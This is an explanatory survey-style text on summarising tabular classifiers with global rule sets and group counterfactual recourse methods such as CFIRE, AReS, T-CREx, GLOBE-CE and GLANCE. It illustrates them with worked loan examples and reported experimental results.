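Even a short summary can include rules that add little. In one six-rule summary of a rearrest model, three rules are special cases of others on the list. For example, one rule covers men under 45 with at least four prior offences, and another gives the same label to those men who also face a light charge. The narrower rule adds no coverage and can matter only when rules conflict and its accuracy decides the outcome.

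### Building rules from feature importance

CFIRE (Müller and colleagues, 2025) starts from feature-importance scores instead of finished rules. The scores can come from any method that rates each feature's importance to a single prediction, such as LIME. CFIRE handles each class separately, so rules for a common class can't fill the whole summary.

For every instance of a class, CFIRE lists the features that account for more than 1% of the total importance. It then finds sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of the instances. There can be very many of these sets, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent, and a set of 20 features has more than a million subsets. CFIRE therefore keeps only the closed sets, which are those that would be important together in fewer instances if any feature were added. For example, if length of employment matters for every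 applicant for whom income and debt both matter, CFIRE drops the set containing only income and debt and keeps the set of all three.

Each remaining set of features becomes a box around the instances that support it. If the box contains too many instances of another class, a decision tree splits it into smaller boxes. Finally, CFIRE selects boxes with the same greedy step as submodular pick, but it aims to cover every instance of the class instead of stopping after K rules.

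Müller and colleagues scored the summaries by F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found, so both errors and missed cases lower it. CFIRE beat an equally long selection of anchors on 13 of the 14 datasets. On a home-loan dataset, for example, its F1 was 0.86 with 14 rules, compared with 0.56 for 14 anchors. An unlimited selection of anchors reached 0.89 but needed 68 rules. Unlimited anchors did better than CFIRE on eight datasets, sometimes by a lot. On a small dataset of wines, they scored 0.87 with about ten rules, while CFIRE scored 0.66 with about four.

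CFIRE was also 3 to 113 times as fast as Anchors on 13 of the datasets, even though it ran three importance methods and kept the most accurate result. The choice of importance method can change the rules a reader sees. For one network that predicts whether people will give blood, rules based on LIME used the amount donated so far and the time since the last donation. Rules based on another method, Integrated Gradients, also used the time since the first donation, and they linked recent donation to the opposite label. The two summaries had almost the same F1, 0.899 and 0.895, so a summary can be faithful to a classifier's outputs without being the only reasonable account of them.

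### Learning a rule set directly

The decision trees in the GLocalX comparison were learned from inputs and the classifier's labels for them, without local explanations. Rule sets can be learned in the same way. The basic design comes from *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016). A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, with a default label for inputs that no rule covers. Lakkaraju and colleagues learned theirs from real outcomes, such as patients' diagnoses, to replace a black box rather than describe one.

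The algorithm first collects combinations of conditions that are common in the data. It then searches for the set of rules with the best total score. The score rewards covering examples correctly and having at least one rule for every class. It penalises errors, extra rules, extra conditions and overlap between rules. Overlap between rules with different labels has its own weight, so users can penalise it more heavily than overlap between rules with the same label.

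With these penalties, adding a rule can lower the score, so the simple greedy method loses its guarantee. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use a local search that both adds and removes rules, and its expected score is at least about 2/5 of the best possible. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the score includes large constants to keep it from going negative. With equal weights, even an empty set of rules would score more than 2/5 of the maximum. The search is also slow, but Filip and Kliegr report in *PyIDS* a later implementation that is up to several orders of magnitude faster.

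*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) applied decision sets to a black box's outputs, with fidelity replacing accuracy in the score. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUSE, a method that lets readers choose how to divide up the summary. MUSE produces rules on two levels. The outer conditions define subgroups, and the inner rules describe how the classifier treats each one. A doctor studying a model of depression could ask for subgroups based on exercise and smoking, and MUSE would then use only those features in the outer conditions.

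A loan officer who is interested in debt might get this summary of the loan model:

- **Low debt:** approve with high income or a guarantor, and reject with neither.
- **High debt:** approve with a guarantor, and reject without one.

This describes the model exactly and shows that income matters only when debt is low. Readers have to work that out for themselves from the four-rule version.

Learning rules directly avoids having to explain each prediction first, and the algorithm can penalise overlap from the start. But the rules can only use combinations of conditions that are frequent enough in the data, so the summary may miss rare behaviour. CFIRE's frequency threshold has a similar effect. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either approach. GLocalX was more faithful than the shallow tree in two rows of the table and less faithful in the other two, and Müller and colleagues compared CFIRE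 only with other methods that start from local explanations.

### When two rules disagree

All of these methods can produce rules with different labels that apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely for anchors, because anchors are precise and the greedy pick favours rules with little overlap. The first of these reasons can be made exact. An input has only one label, so whenever two rules disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. If rules A and B give different labels, and both precisions come from the same distribution of inputs, then

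share of inputs in conflict ≤ (1 − prec(A)) · cov(A) + (1 − prec(B)) · cov(B)

Two rules with 95% precision and 10% coverage each can conflict on at most 1% of inputs. In the merged loan summary, "no G, so reject" has precision 3/4 and coverage 1/2, while "I and D, so approve" is never wrong. These two rules can therefore conflict on at most 1/8 of inputs, and they do conflict on exactly one in eight applicant types.

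Conflicts are much more common in CFIRE's summaries. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity as the share of inputs to which rules for more than one class apply. Average ambiguity ranged from 2% to 88%, depending on the dataset and the importance method. Ambiguity can be high even when fidelity is good, as on one breast-cancer dataset, where a version of CFIRE had an F1 of 0.97 and an ambiguity of 20%. When rules conflict, CFIRE uses the one with the highest accuracy, and the F1 score reflects only that final choice.

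Their remedy is to remove rules that rarely determine a label. They count each rule's "wins", which are the inputs in the reference data whose label it determines. They then delete rules, starting with those that have the fewest wins, as long as accuracy on that data stays within a set tolerance.

With zero tolerance, only rules that never win are deleted. This made the summaries 5% to 16% shorter on average, depending on the importance method, and reduced ambiguity by 5% to 21%. With a tolerance of 5%, the summaries became 31% to 45% shorter and ambiguity fell by 32% to 47%. Average F1 on new data changed by less than 0.1% in both cases, so many of the deleted rules had been adding conflicts without improving predictions. On one artificial dataset, however, 30% to 50% of inputs were still ambiguous.

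There are several ways to handle the conflicts that are left, and each asks something different of the reader.

When rules that apply to the same input give different predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues would alert the user and suggest investigating further. This is the most cautious option, and it keeps the user from relying on a doubtful rule. But it leaves the user without a prediction unless they query the classifier.

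Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest **raising the precision threshold**. By the formula above, going from 95% to 99% precision cuts the maximum conflict to a fifth if coverage stays the same. But stricter rules tend to be longer and narrower, so the reader has more to read and the rules leave more cases uncovered.

**The rules can be put in order.** In a decision list, the first rule that applies decides, so rules cannot conflict. Ordering can also shorten a summary. "If G, approve; else if I and D, approve; else reject" describes the loan model exactly with three conditions, while the unordered version needs seven. But each rule depends on all the rules above it. To see who gets rejected, a reader must work out that the final "else" means having no guarantor and lacking high income, low debt or both.

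A decision list gets harder to read as it grows. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted the conditions a reader has to check for each rule, including those in earlier rules. On medical data, the average was 8.5 for an 11-rule decision list and 3.2 for a 12-rule decision set. The list also had no rules for two rare blood cancers. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) reports that researchers generally consider unordered sets easier to interpret.

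**The rules can vote.** GLocalX and CFIRE give the decision to the most accurate rule that applies, while a majority vote would count every such rule equally. Either way, every covered input gets an answer unless the vote is tied. But a reader who finds one matching rule still has to check the rest, because another might overrule it. If accuracy decides, they also need to see each rule's accuracy. In a majority vote, near-duplicate rules can outvote a better one. A majority vote would also tie in the merged loan summary, where one rule predicts approval for the applicant and another predicts rejection.

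Even a method that penalises overlap between rules still needs a default label for cases that no rule covers and a tie-break for cases that several rules cover. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2016 experiments, between 14% and 22% of cases fell into one of these two groups.

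## How can one rule say what would flip the prediction for a whole group?

A rule such as "no guarantor and low income, so reject" describes which applicants the classifier rejects, but not what would change the decision. Rejected applicants want to know what would change it, and so does an auditor who suspects that some groups have to change more than others to be accepted.

### From one counterexample to thousands

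Wachter and colleagues treated the search for a single counterexample as an optimisation problem. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an instance x, and let y′ be the score the person wants. The counterexample is the altered instance x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is small when the altered instance's score is close to the target y′, and d is the distance between the original and altered instances. The search raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′.

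The choice of d determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. Counterexamples found with this distance tend to leave most features unchanged. They tried it on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, some counterexamples had impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. The suggested distance left the grade averages unchanged and changed the exam scores instead.

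They printed the results for five students, each in the form "if your exam score was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". The explanations for the only two Black students added "and you were 'white'". A reader can spot that pattern by comparing five sentences, but *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) studied an income classifier that gave 19,199 people the unfavourable label. If each person had a separate counterexample, the reader would have to do all the grouping.

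Averaging the changes that individuals need can produce a rule that fails for everyone in the group. Suppose a bank requires an income of at least £40,000 and debts of at most £10,000. One applicant earns £50,000 and owes £20,000, so she needs to owe £10,000 less. Another earns £30,000 and owes £5,000, so he needs to earn £10,000 more. The average change is to earn £5,000 more and owe £5,000 less, which isn't enough for either of them. When Rawal and Lakkaraju averaged individual changes over subgroups, they found the resulting summaries incorrect and misleading.

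### Subgroup, condition and change

Rawal and Lakkaraju's own method, AReS (short for Actionable Recourse Summaries), searches for shared changes directly. Each rule in an AReS summary is a triple (q, c, c′), where q describes a subgroup, c is a condition that some of its members meet, and c′ is what should replace that condition. These three rules come from a summary of a neural network that scores loan applicants:

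| Subgroup (q) | Condition (c) | Change to (c′) |
|---|---|---|
| men who are not foreign workers | missed payments and critical loans | missed payments and no critical loans |
| men who are foreign workers | no skilled job, at most one year in the job | skilled job, at least four years in the job |
| women | unmarried, does not own a house | married, owns a house |

The condition and the change must involve the same features, and at least one value must differ. As in MUSE, the user can restrict q to chosen features, such as sex or race. If a person meets the conditions of several rules, AReS uses the one with the highest success rate.

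The rule "Get married and buy a house" is poor advice for a loan applicant, but it may be useful to an auditor because it suggests that the model uses marital status. It doesn't establish that marriage matters by itself, because the rule changes both features at once.

### How AReS scores a summary

AReS scores a summary on four measures. Incorrect recourse and coverage count people who received the unfavourable label, while feature cost and size of change are totals over the rules:

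- **Incorrect recourse** counts the cases where a person meets a rule's conditions but the change doesn't flip the prediction.
- **Coverage** counts the people who meet the conditions of at least one rule.
- **Feature cost** adds up the difficulty of every feature that the rules change.
- **Size of change** adds up how far the rules move each feature. For a numerical feature, which AReS first sorts into ranges, moving to the next range counts as 1.

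The search then solves

maximise λ₁(U₁ − incorrect recourse) + λ₂ · coverage + λ₃(U₃ − feature cost) + λ₄(U₄ − size of change)

The constants U₁, U₃ and U₄ are upper bounds that keep the terms from going negative. The method accounts for the reader's effort only by limiting the number of rules, the number of conditions in any one rule, and the number of different subgroups. Rawal and Lakkaraju set these limits to 20, 7 and 10.

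The earlier loan model illustrates the measures. It approves anyone who has a guarantor, or both high income and low debt, and it rejects three types of applicant. Suppose that changing income or debt costs 1 and finding a guarantor costs 3.

| Summary | Covered | Incorrect | Feature cost | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** No guarantor → guarantor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **B.** High debt → low debt; low income → high income | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
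| **C.** One tailored rule for each rejected type, using only income and debt | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both of B's failures involve the applicant with low income and high debt, who meets both conditions but whom neither change helps. A scores at least as well as C on every measure, yet the cost to each applicant who follows A is 3, compared with an average of 4/3 for C. This happens because the cost totals do not depend on how many people each rule applies to, so a difficult change counts the same whether a dozen people or thousands would have to make it.

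To set the weights λ₁ to λ₄, Rawal and Lakkaraju started all four at 100 and lowered them in turn. They stopped when the summary, tested on a validation sample, covered fewer than 95% of people, applied several rules to more than 2%, or gave advice that failed for more than 15%.

### Finding the rules and pricing the changes

The candidate conditions come from Apriori, an algorithm that finds every combination of conditions that holds for at least a set share of instances, here 1%. It starts with single conditions and extends only the common ones, because adding a condition can never make a combination more common. Even so, 1,000 combinations for each of q, c and c′ would give a billion possible triples, although requiring c and c′ to use the same features eliminates most of them.

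Numerical features are a weak point of AReS because wide ranges make the changes crude, and narrow ones may contain too few people to pass the 1% threshold. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) identifies this problem and reports significant improvements on continuous data from generating candidates differently.

Finding the best set of triples is NP-hard, so AReS uses an approximate local search, similar to the one used to learn decision sets. It stops when no change to the rules improves the score by more than a small margin.

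The feature costs are meant to come from experts. People find it hard to put a number on the difficulty of raising one's income, but they can usually judge whether that is harder than opening another bank account. AReS converts such comparisons into costs with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an expert considers feature i harder to change than feature j is

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

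where βᵢ and βⱼ are the two costs. If four out of five experts say that income is harder to change than debt, the costs differ by ln 4, or about 1.4.

The comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so costs of 1.4 for income and 0 for debt fit these answers as well as 11.4 and 10 do. But AReS adds costs together, which means their absolute size matters too. With the first pair, lowering debt has zero cost, while with the second, changing both features costs almost twice as much as changing income alone. The estimation method has to choose between such pairs using a prior assumption about which costs are plausible.

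### What the guarantee allows

Rawal and Lakkaraju prove an upper bound on failing advice. If every affected person has some change that would work, the share who get an incorrect recommendation is at most 1 − ρ. Here ρ is the approximation ratio, the fraction of the best possible score that the local search is certain to reach. With k constraints,

ρ = 1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

where δ is a small positive number. AReS has three constraints, so ρ is just under 1/5.33, or 0.1875. The guarantee therefore permits about 81% of people to receive advice that fails.

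Even this figure is proved only for a summary with a single rule and with the weights on coverage and cost set to zero. With the limit of 20 rules used in the experiments, the same algebra gives a bound of about 16 failures per person, which places no limit on the share of people who get bad advice. An empty summary would also meet any bound of this kind, because it gives no advice. The case for AReS therefore rests on its experimental results.

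### How often the changes worked

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on three datasets: COMPAS, with 7,214 defendants whom a model rates for risk of reoffending; German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants; and a third with 18,876 defendants seeking bail. The table gives recourse accuracy, the share of affected people for whom the recommended change flips the prediction. The figures in brackets are the best results from methods that choose a change for each person separately.

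| Classifier | COMPAS | German Credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 3 layers | 99.4% (99.4%) | 78.2% (50.3%) | 96.8% (92.2%) |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 98.7% (99.7%) | 83.0% (68.3%) | 96.2% (92.3%) |
| Random forest | 72.4% (65.9%) | 39.9% (31.3%) | 97.1% (92.4%) |
| Boosted trees | 76.2% (60.1%) | 58.3% (24.4%) | 97.8% (93.0%) |
| Logistic regression | 99.5% (100%) | 99.6% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
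| Support vector machine | 99.6% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

These results are far better than the guarantee, but they vary widely. With every classifier, AReS found changes that worked for at least 96% of people in the bail data. For the random forest on German Credit, three in five rejected applicants would have been rejected again after making the changes listed in the summary. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend showing each rule's accuracy next to it, which a reader would need for a model like this one.

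Shared rules often beat changes chosen for each person, even though a method that tailors the change and checks it against the real classifier should do at least as well. But one of the rivals, AR, was designed for linear models. For the neural networks and tree models, Rawal and Lakkaraju applied it to linear approximations, so a change that worked on the approximation could fail on the classifier itself. On logistic regression, where AR could use the model's own coefficients, it reached 100% on all three datasets.

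They also built and tested each summary on the same half of the data, after training the classifier on the other half. The accuracies therefore describe the people used to fit the rules, and might be lower for new applicants. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) reports that a slightly different implementation of AReS, given enough time, produced results similar to the original ones.

AReS had the lowest average feature cost in all 18 comparisons. Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated the pairwise comparisons behind these costs by drawing a random probability for each pair of features, rather than asking experts. The result suggests AReS can keep a given cost low, but it isn't evidence that real people would find its changes easier. Each method's average also includes only the people for whom the change worked, so the averages cover different people.

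### One action for each leaf

In an AReS summary, a person can match two rules that recommend different actions, or match none. *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) rules out both by using a decision tree, where every person reaches exactly one leaf and each leaf has one action.

Their main example is a company that wants fewer employees to leave. Suppose it transfers one employee to another department "because you are over 35 and work in sales", but gives a pay rise to a colleague who is also over 35 and works in sales. The stated reason fits both, so it can't explain why the company treated them differently. In a tree, any two people given different actions differ on at least one of the tests that led to their leaves.

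For the loan model, a tree could split the rejected applicants by debt. Those with low debt would raise their income, and those with high debt would find a guarantor. Each action would flip the prediction for everyone in its group.

The method looks for the tree that minimises

average of (cost + γ · failure) + λ · number of leaves

where failure is 1 if the action leaves the prediction unchanged and 0 if it flips it. An extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the average by more than λ. This also limits the size of the best tree. A tree with one leaf and no change has zero cost and fails for everyone, so its total is at most γ + λ. The best tree can't have a higher total, and its leaves alone contribute λ each, so it has at most (γ + λ)/λ leaves. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.05, for example, the limit is 21.

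One way Kanamori and colleagues measure the size of a change is by the largest shift in percentile rank among the features that change. Moving from the 30th to the 50th percentile of income counts as 0.2. This puts income, working hours and other features on a common scale, but it ignores all shifts except the largest, so changing three features by 20 percentiles each counts the same as changing only one of them by 20.

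The algorithm learns the tree by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing splits. It finds the best action for each leaf's group of people using mixed-integer linear optimisation, an exact method for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

In one tree for a dataset of IBM employees, the action in one leaf is to end overtime and raise monthly income by $2,276. This flips the prediction for 75% of the employees in that leaf, with a cost score of 0.303. In another leaf, reducing business travel and raising monthly income by $8,502 flips the prediction for 94.4%, with a cost score of 0.710.

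On the employees used to build the summaries, the trees had lower costs and fewer failures than AReS. On new employees, the trees' average cost was still lower (0.383 compared with 0.450), but their actions failed slightly more often (31.8% of the time compared with 29.8%). Cost plus failure rate was 0.701 for the trees and 0.748 for AReS, a smaller difference than the spread in either method's results. The trees' firmer advantage is that they give each employee exactly one action.

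### Regions to aim for

T-CREx, from Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, gives people a range of values to reach instead of a fixed change. It combines rules that describe favourable regions with "metarules" that specify who should aim for which region. The method works as follows:

1. It trains a decision tree on the classifier's outputs. Every node of the tree, including the internal ones, is a candidate region.
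2. It keeps the regions that contain at least a share ρ of the data and in which at least a share τ of the instances get the desired label. If one such region lies inside another, it keeps only the larger one. (This ρ has nothing to do with the approximation ratio above.)
3. It cuts the whole input space into cells along the boundaries of these regions. Everyone in the same cell has to change the same features to reach any given region.
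4. For each cell, it picks the region that requires the fewest feature changes. If several tie, it picks the one that contains the most data.
5. It trains a second tree to join cells with the same best region. The leaves of this tree are the metarules.

In the loan model, suppose the first tree yields two favourable regions: applicants with a guarantor, who make up half of all applicants, and applicants with high income, low debt and no guarantor, who make up an eighth. Each rejected type can reach the guarantor region with one change. Two of them can also reach the other region with one change, but the guarantor region contains more people. The summary is therefore a single metarule for every rejected applicant, which is to find a guarantor. T-CREx counts how many features change and ignores the size and difficulty of each change, including how hard it is to find a guarantor.

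For a classifier that predicts high or low income from census data, T-CREx produced two regions and five metarules. To flip the prediction for an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week, the person would need to be married and have at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours. At 55, the same person would also need to work at least 41 hours. The metarules show that age alone changes the conditions for flipping the prediction.

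T-CREx has no way to exclude impossible changes. On a diabetes dataset, one region required a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30. It was the best region for 12 of the 23 test patients the model classed as diabetic. Six of them already had low enough glucose, so the only change left for them was to be younger. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge this is a serious limitation for recourse, though they think it may matter less for understanding a model's biases.

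They compared T-CREx with AReS and two methods that explain one instance at a time, on nine datasets. With τ = 0.99, T-CREx had the most accurate regions on eight datasets, and AReS narrowly beat it on the ninth. With τ = 0.9, T-CREx's regions contained the most data on all nine. T-CREx was also much faster. It processed all the test inputs from the nine datasets in less than five seconds, while AReS took about 13 times that long, on average, to process one input from a credit dataset.

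Accuracy here means the share of instances already in a region that have the desired label, not how often a person who moves into the region gets that label. Suppose 90% of people who earn over £40,000 get loans, mostly because they also have little debt. Someone with heavy debts who raises their income to £41,000 enters the region but may still be rejected. When Chatzis and colleagues tested changes from T-CREx on a neural network for the IBM data, the changes failed for 77% of people with τ = 0.9 and 65% with τ = 0.99. These failure rates also depend on how the test turns a range of values into one specific change.

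### Leaving the trade-off to the user

AReS and the trees of Kanamori and colleagues need weights for cost and failure before the search begins. A user who dislikes the result has to change the weights and search again. SOGAR, by Chatzis and colleagues, avoids this. It also assigns one action to each leaf of a small decision tree, but it returns every combination of cost and failures for which no other tree of the permitted size can improve one without worsening the other.

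This is feasible because a tree's total cost and total failures are the sums of those in its two branches, so the algorithm can solve each branch separately and discard any partial solution that another beats on both measures. The results are optimal only for the data, the possible splits and the list of actions that the user supplies, and the stored results may not fit in memory for very large datasets.

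In Chatzis and colleagues' tests, SOGAR had a lower sum of cost and failure rate than AReS, Kanamori and colleagues' trees and T-CREx, although they reported the best of SOGAR's many summaries and only one from each other method. For the income classifier with 19,199 unfavourable predictions, SOGAR returned 4,142 optimal trees. The user can choose an acceptable failure rate and look up the lowest-cost tree that achieves it, without reading them all.

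## Do shared directions or a few shared actions work better than fixed changes?

AReS and the trees of Kanamori and colleagues assign the same change to everyone in a group. To work for the whole group, that change has to be large enough for the person furthest from approval, so everyone else does more than they need to. Suppose a bank approves incomes of £40,000 or more, and three rejected applicants earn £38,000, £35,000 and £20,000:

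| Shared change | Approved | Average raise among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| earn £2,000 more | 1 of 3 | £2,000 |
| earn £5,000 more | 2 of 3 | £5,000 |
| earn £20,000 more | 3 of 3 | £20,000 |
| earn £5,000 or £20,000 more, whichever is the smallest that works | 3 of 3 | £10,000 |
| earn more, by as much as each person needs | 3 of 3 | £9,000 |

No single raise below £20,000 gets all three approved, even though the first applicant is only £2,000 short. The last two rows show that the bank can instead offer a few fixed changes and let applicants choose, or name a direction and let each applicant go as far as they need.

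### One direction, with a different step for each person

*GLOBE-CE* uses a shared direction. It changes an input x to

x′ = x + kδ

where δ is the same for the whole group and k is the smallest step that flips the prediction for that particular input. The search works like this:

1. It generates many random changes that all have the same cost.
2. It applies each one to every rejected input and keeps the one that flips the most predictions.
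3. It stretches or shrinks that change for each input and records the smallest version that works.

The method can add more directions, each time choosing the one that flips the most of the remaining inputs. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on a black box.

For a linear classifier, one direction is enough. Suppose the classifier approves anyone whose score w·x + b is at least zero, and an applicant's score is −s. A step of size k raises the score by k(w·δ), so the applicant needs k = s/(w·δ). If cost is straight-line distance, this step costs

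k‖δ‖ = s · ‖δ‖/(w·δ)

Only s differs between applicants. The direction that makes the fraction smallest is therefore the cheapest direction for all of them.

This fails when the boundary has corners, as with the earlier bank that set limits on both income and debt. One applicant needed to owe £10,000 less, and another needed to earn £10,000 more. If both follow the direction "earn more and owe less, in equal amounts", both get approved, but each also makes a £10,000 change they didn't need. Having two directions, one for income and one for debt, would avoid those unneeded changes.

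### Why a shifted category reads as a rule

A shift can add £5,000 to an income, but adding 0.3 to "rents a home" makes no sense. Classifiers often store a category as a one-hot code, a row of numbers with a 1 for the current value and 0s elsewhere. *GLOBE-CE* adds the shift to this row and picks the category with the largest entry.

Let F be a person's current value, and let M be the value with the largest shift, δ_M. There are two cases:

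- If F is already M, its entry becomes 1 + δ_M. This is still the largest entry, so the value stays the same.
- If F is a different value, its entry becomes 1 + δ_F and M's entry becomes δ_M. No other entry is larger than M's, so the value changes to M if δ_M > 1 + δ_F, and otherwise stays at F.

Everyone whose value changes therefore ends up at M, and the shift reads as "if F, then M". With a step of size k, the change happens when

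k > 1/(δ_M − δ_F)

A larger step can only add rules. The values with the lowest shifts change first.

For example, a housing feature might have shifts of −1 for living with family, 0 for renting, 1/2 for having a mortgage and 1 for owning outright. People who live with family switch to owning outright once k exceeds 1/2, renters once it exceeds 1, and people with a mortgage once it exceeds 2. No step along this direction can move renters to one value and people with a mortgage to another.

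On the German Credit data, *GLOBE-CE* lists the rules in the order in which a growing step adds them. The numbers for each feature are codes for its values:

| Rule added | Newly flipped | Their average cost | Total flipped | Average cost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| account status 2 → 4 | 33.5% | 1.00 | 33.5% | 1.00 |
| account status 3 → 4 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 36.0% | 1.00 |
| account status 1 → 4 | 45.2% | 1.00 | 81.2% | 1.00 |
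| telephone 2 → 1 | 2.5% | 1.80 | 83.7% | 1.02 |
| any other employment → 4 | 10.2% | 1.95 | 93.9% | 1.12 |

The first three rules amount to one instruction, "move to account status 4", which flips the decision for four in five rejected applicants. The rules accumulate, so most people who need the telephone rule must also change their account status, which is why they average close to two changes.

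### Comparison with AReS

*GLOBE-CE* tests its method against AReS and a faster variant, Fast AReS, on four datasets with three kinds of model. The table gives coverage, counting only successful flips, with computing time in seconds in brackets. HELOC is a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 numerical features.

| Data | Model | AReS | Fast AReS | One direction | Three directions |
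|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | neural network | 51% (101) | 64% (32) | 66% (7) | 70% (9) |
| German Credit | neural network | 73% (2,712) | 72% (13) | 85% (2) | 90% (3) |
| Card default | neural network | 7% (7,984) | 99.8% (37) | 98.5% (4) | 100% (8) |
| HELOC | neural network | 5.4% (9,999) | 52% (109) | 93% (5) | 95% (5) |
| HELOC | boosted trees | 1.7% (9,999) | 28% (94) | 58% (5) | 80% (6) |
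| HELOC | logistic regression | 4.8% (9,999) | 92% (127) | 100% (3) | 100% (4) |

Much of the gap between 93% and 5.4% on HELOC comes from the time AReS needs. The researchers treated anything over 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) as too slow, and five of the twelve AReS runs have a listed time of 9,999 seconds. AReS improves if it runs for longer, but on HELOC it took over 18 hours to reach levels that Fast AReS reached within five minutes.

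The setup, which the researchers intended as a stress test, also put AReS at a disadvantage. AReS had to explain the whole population without any user-chosen subgroups, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of candidate conditions weakened it.

Fast AReS is a better test of what fixed changes can do. On HELOC, it flipped 52% of the neural network's rejections at an average cost of 5.5, while one shared direction flipped 93% at an average cost of 4.3. For logistic regression, the gap in coverage was only eight percentage points. On COMPAS with boosted trees, Fast AReS reached 83%, compared with 78% for a single direction and 91% for three.

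### A few actions to choose from

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026) object in *GLANCE* that a direction is not a complete action because it doesn't specify how far to move. If each step length counts as a separate action, one direction can produce dozens of actions. For boosted trees on COMPAS, GLOBE-CE's default output contained 67 actions.

They instead look for a small set of at most s fixed actions that flips as many predictions as possible at the lowest average cost. Each person takes the lowest-cost action that works for them. Finding the best set is NP-hard even if cost doesn't matter and all the possible actions are known, because it includes the problem of choosing s sets that cover as many people as possible.

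Their algorithm groups people both by who they are and by what they need to change:

1. It divides the rejected people into many small clusters with similar features.
2. For the centre of each cluster, it generates several different changes that would flip the prediction.
3. It repeatedly merges the two closest clusters and pools their changes. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their centres plus the distance between their average changes.
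4. When s clusters remain, it picks from each one the change that flips the most of its members.

Step 3 can group people who have little in common. For example, a young renter and an older homeowner might both lack only a guarantor. Clustering by features alone would probably separate them and might group each with people who need something else.

An earlier version of *GLANCE* (2024) also describes a second algorithm, T-GLANCE, which builds a decision tree from the top down. It finds an action for each possible branch and chooses the split based on the share of people whose predictions those actions flip. Users can choose which features the tree may split on, so a bank could, for example, set one policy for each age group. The branch a person falls into determines their action, whereas the clustering algorithm (called C-GLANCE in that version) lets people pick from a common list.

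The table shows the results for neural networks, with each method limited to four actions. Each cell gives the share of rejected people whose decision was flipped, with the average cost in brackets. CET is the tree method of Kanamori and colleagues.

| Data | Fast AReS | CET | GLOBE-CE | GLANCE (clusters) | T-GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12% (1.0) | no result in 20 hours | 99.9% (3.3) | 100% (4.6) | 100% (4.4) |
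| COMPAS | 55% (1.2) | 64% (1.0) | 100% (2.8) | 100% (2.3) | 99.5% (2.6) |
| Card default | 19% (1.0) | 99% (6.3) | 81% (3.8) | 100% (1.2) | 100% (1.5) |
| German Credit | 52% (1.0) | 97% (1.6) | 95% (2.1) | 95% (1.3) | 97% (1.6) |
| HELOC | 12% (1.0) | 87% (8.7) | 47% (20.4) | 99.9% (11.2) | 99.8% (10.9) |

Four fixed actions were enough to flip at least 95% of rejections on every dataset. GLOBE-CE did much worse on HELOC in this comparison than in its original tests, because it could no longer use a different step length for each person.

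As in the earlier AReS tests, the average costs cover only people whose prediction flipped, so Fast AReS has a low average cost partly because it mostly helps people who were already close to approval. Adding an action can also raise a summary's average cost without making anyone worse off. For example, if the average is below 10, a new action with a cost of 10 will raise it by helping people no other action helped.

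In 72 comparisons with other methods, the clustering algorithm was at least as good on both measures and better on one in 41 cases. The reverse was true in one case. In the other 30, neither method was better overall, often because the competing method required easier changes but helped fewer people. T-GLANCE did better in 30 comparisons and worse in two.

Other researchers select shared actions with mathematical optimisation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe that uses column generation, which starts with a few candidate actions and adds new ones only when they would improve the solution. The method therefore doesn't have to list every possible action in advance.

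### A formula that also serves new people

Instead of a fixed change or a direction, a summary can give a formula that works out each person's change from their features. Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations*, a paper at the ICML conference, learn a map of the form

g(x) = Ax + b

where A is a matrix that stretches, shrinks or mixes the features and b is a shift. If A leaves every feature as it is, the map is just the fixed change b. The method looks for the map that moves the group the shortest total squared distance while giving every member the desired label. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.

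The method also limits how much closer together the map can move the group's members. Without such a limit, the solution that requires the least change may send everyone to almost the same place. Valero-Leal and colleagues give the example of directing all house buyers to the one nearest affordable house.

In the income example, moving each applicant separately puts all three at exactly £40,000. Suppose the map must preserve at least half of the original gaps between them. The cheapest map is then

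new income = half the old income + £30,000

which takes the three applicants to £49,000, £47,500 and £40,000. Their average raise is £14,500, compared with £9,000 when each person moves only as far as necessary and £20,000 for the fixed change. A new applicant who earns £30,000 can use the same formula to get a target of £45,000, with no new search.

The formula also has far fewer numbers to learn. For 200 people and 10 features, separate counterexamples require 2,000 numbers. A map with a symmetric matrix needs 65, and one that rescales each feature separately needs 20.

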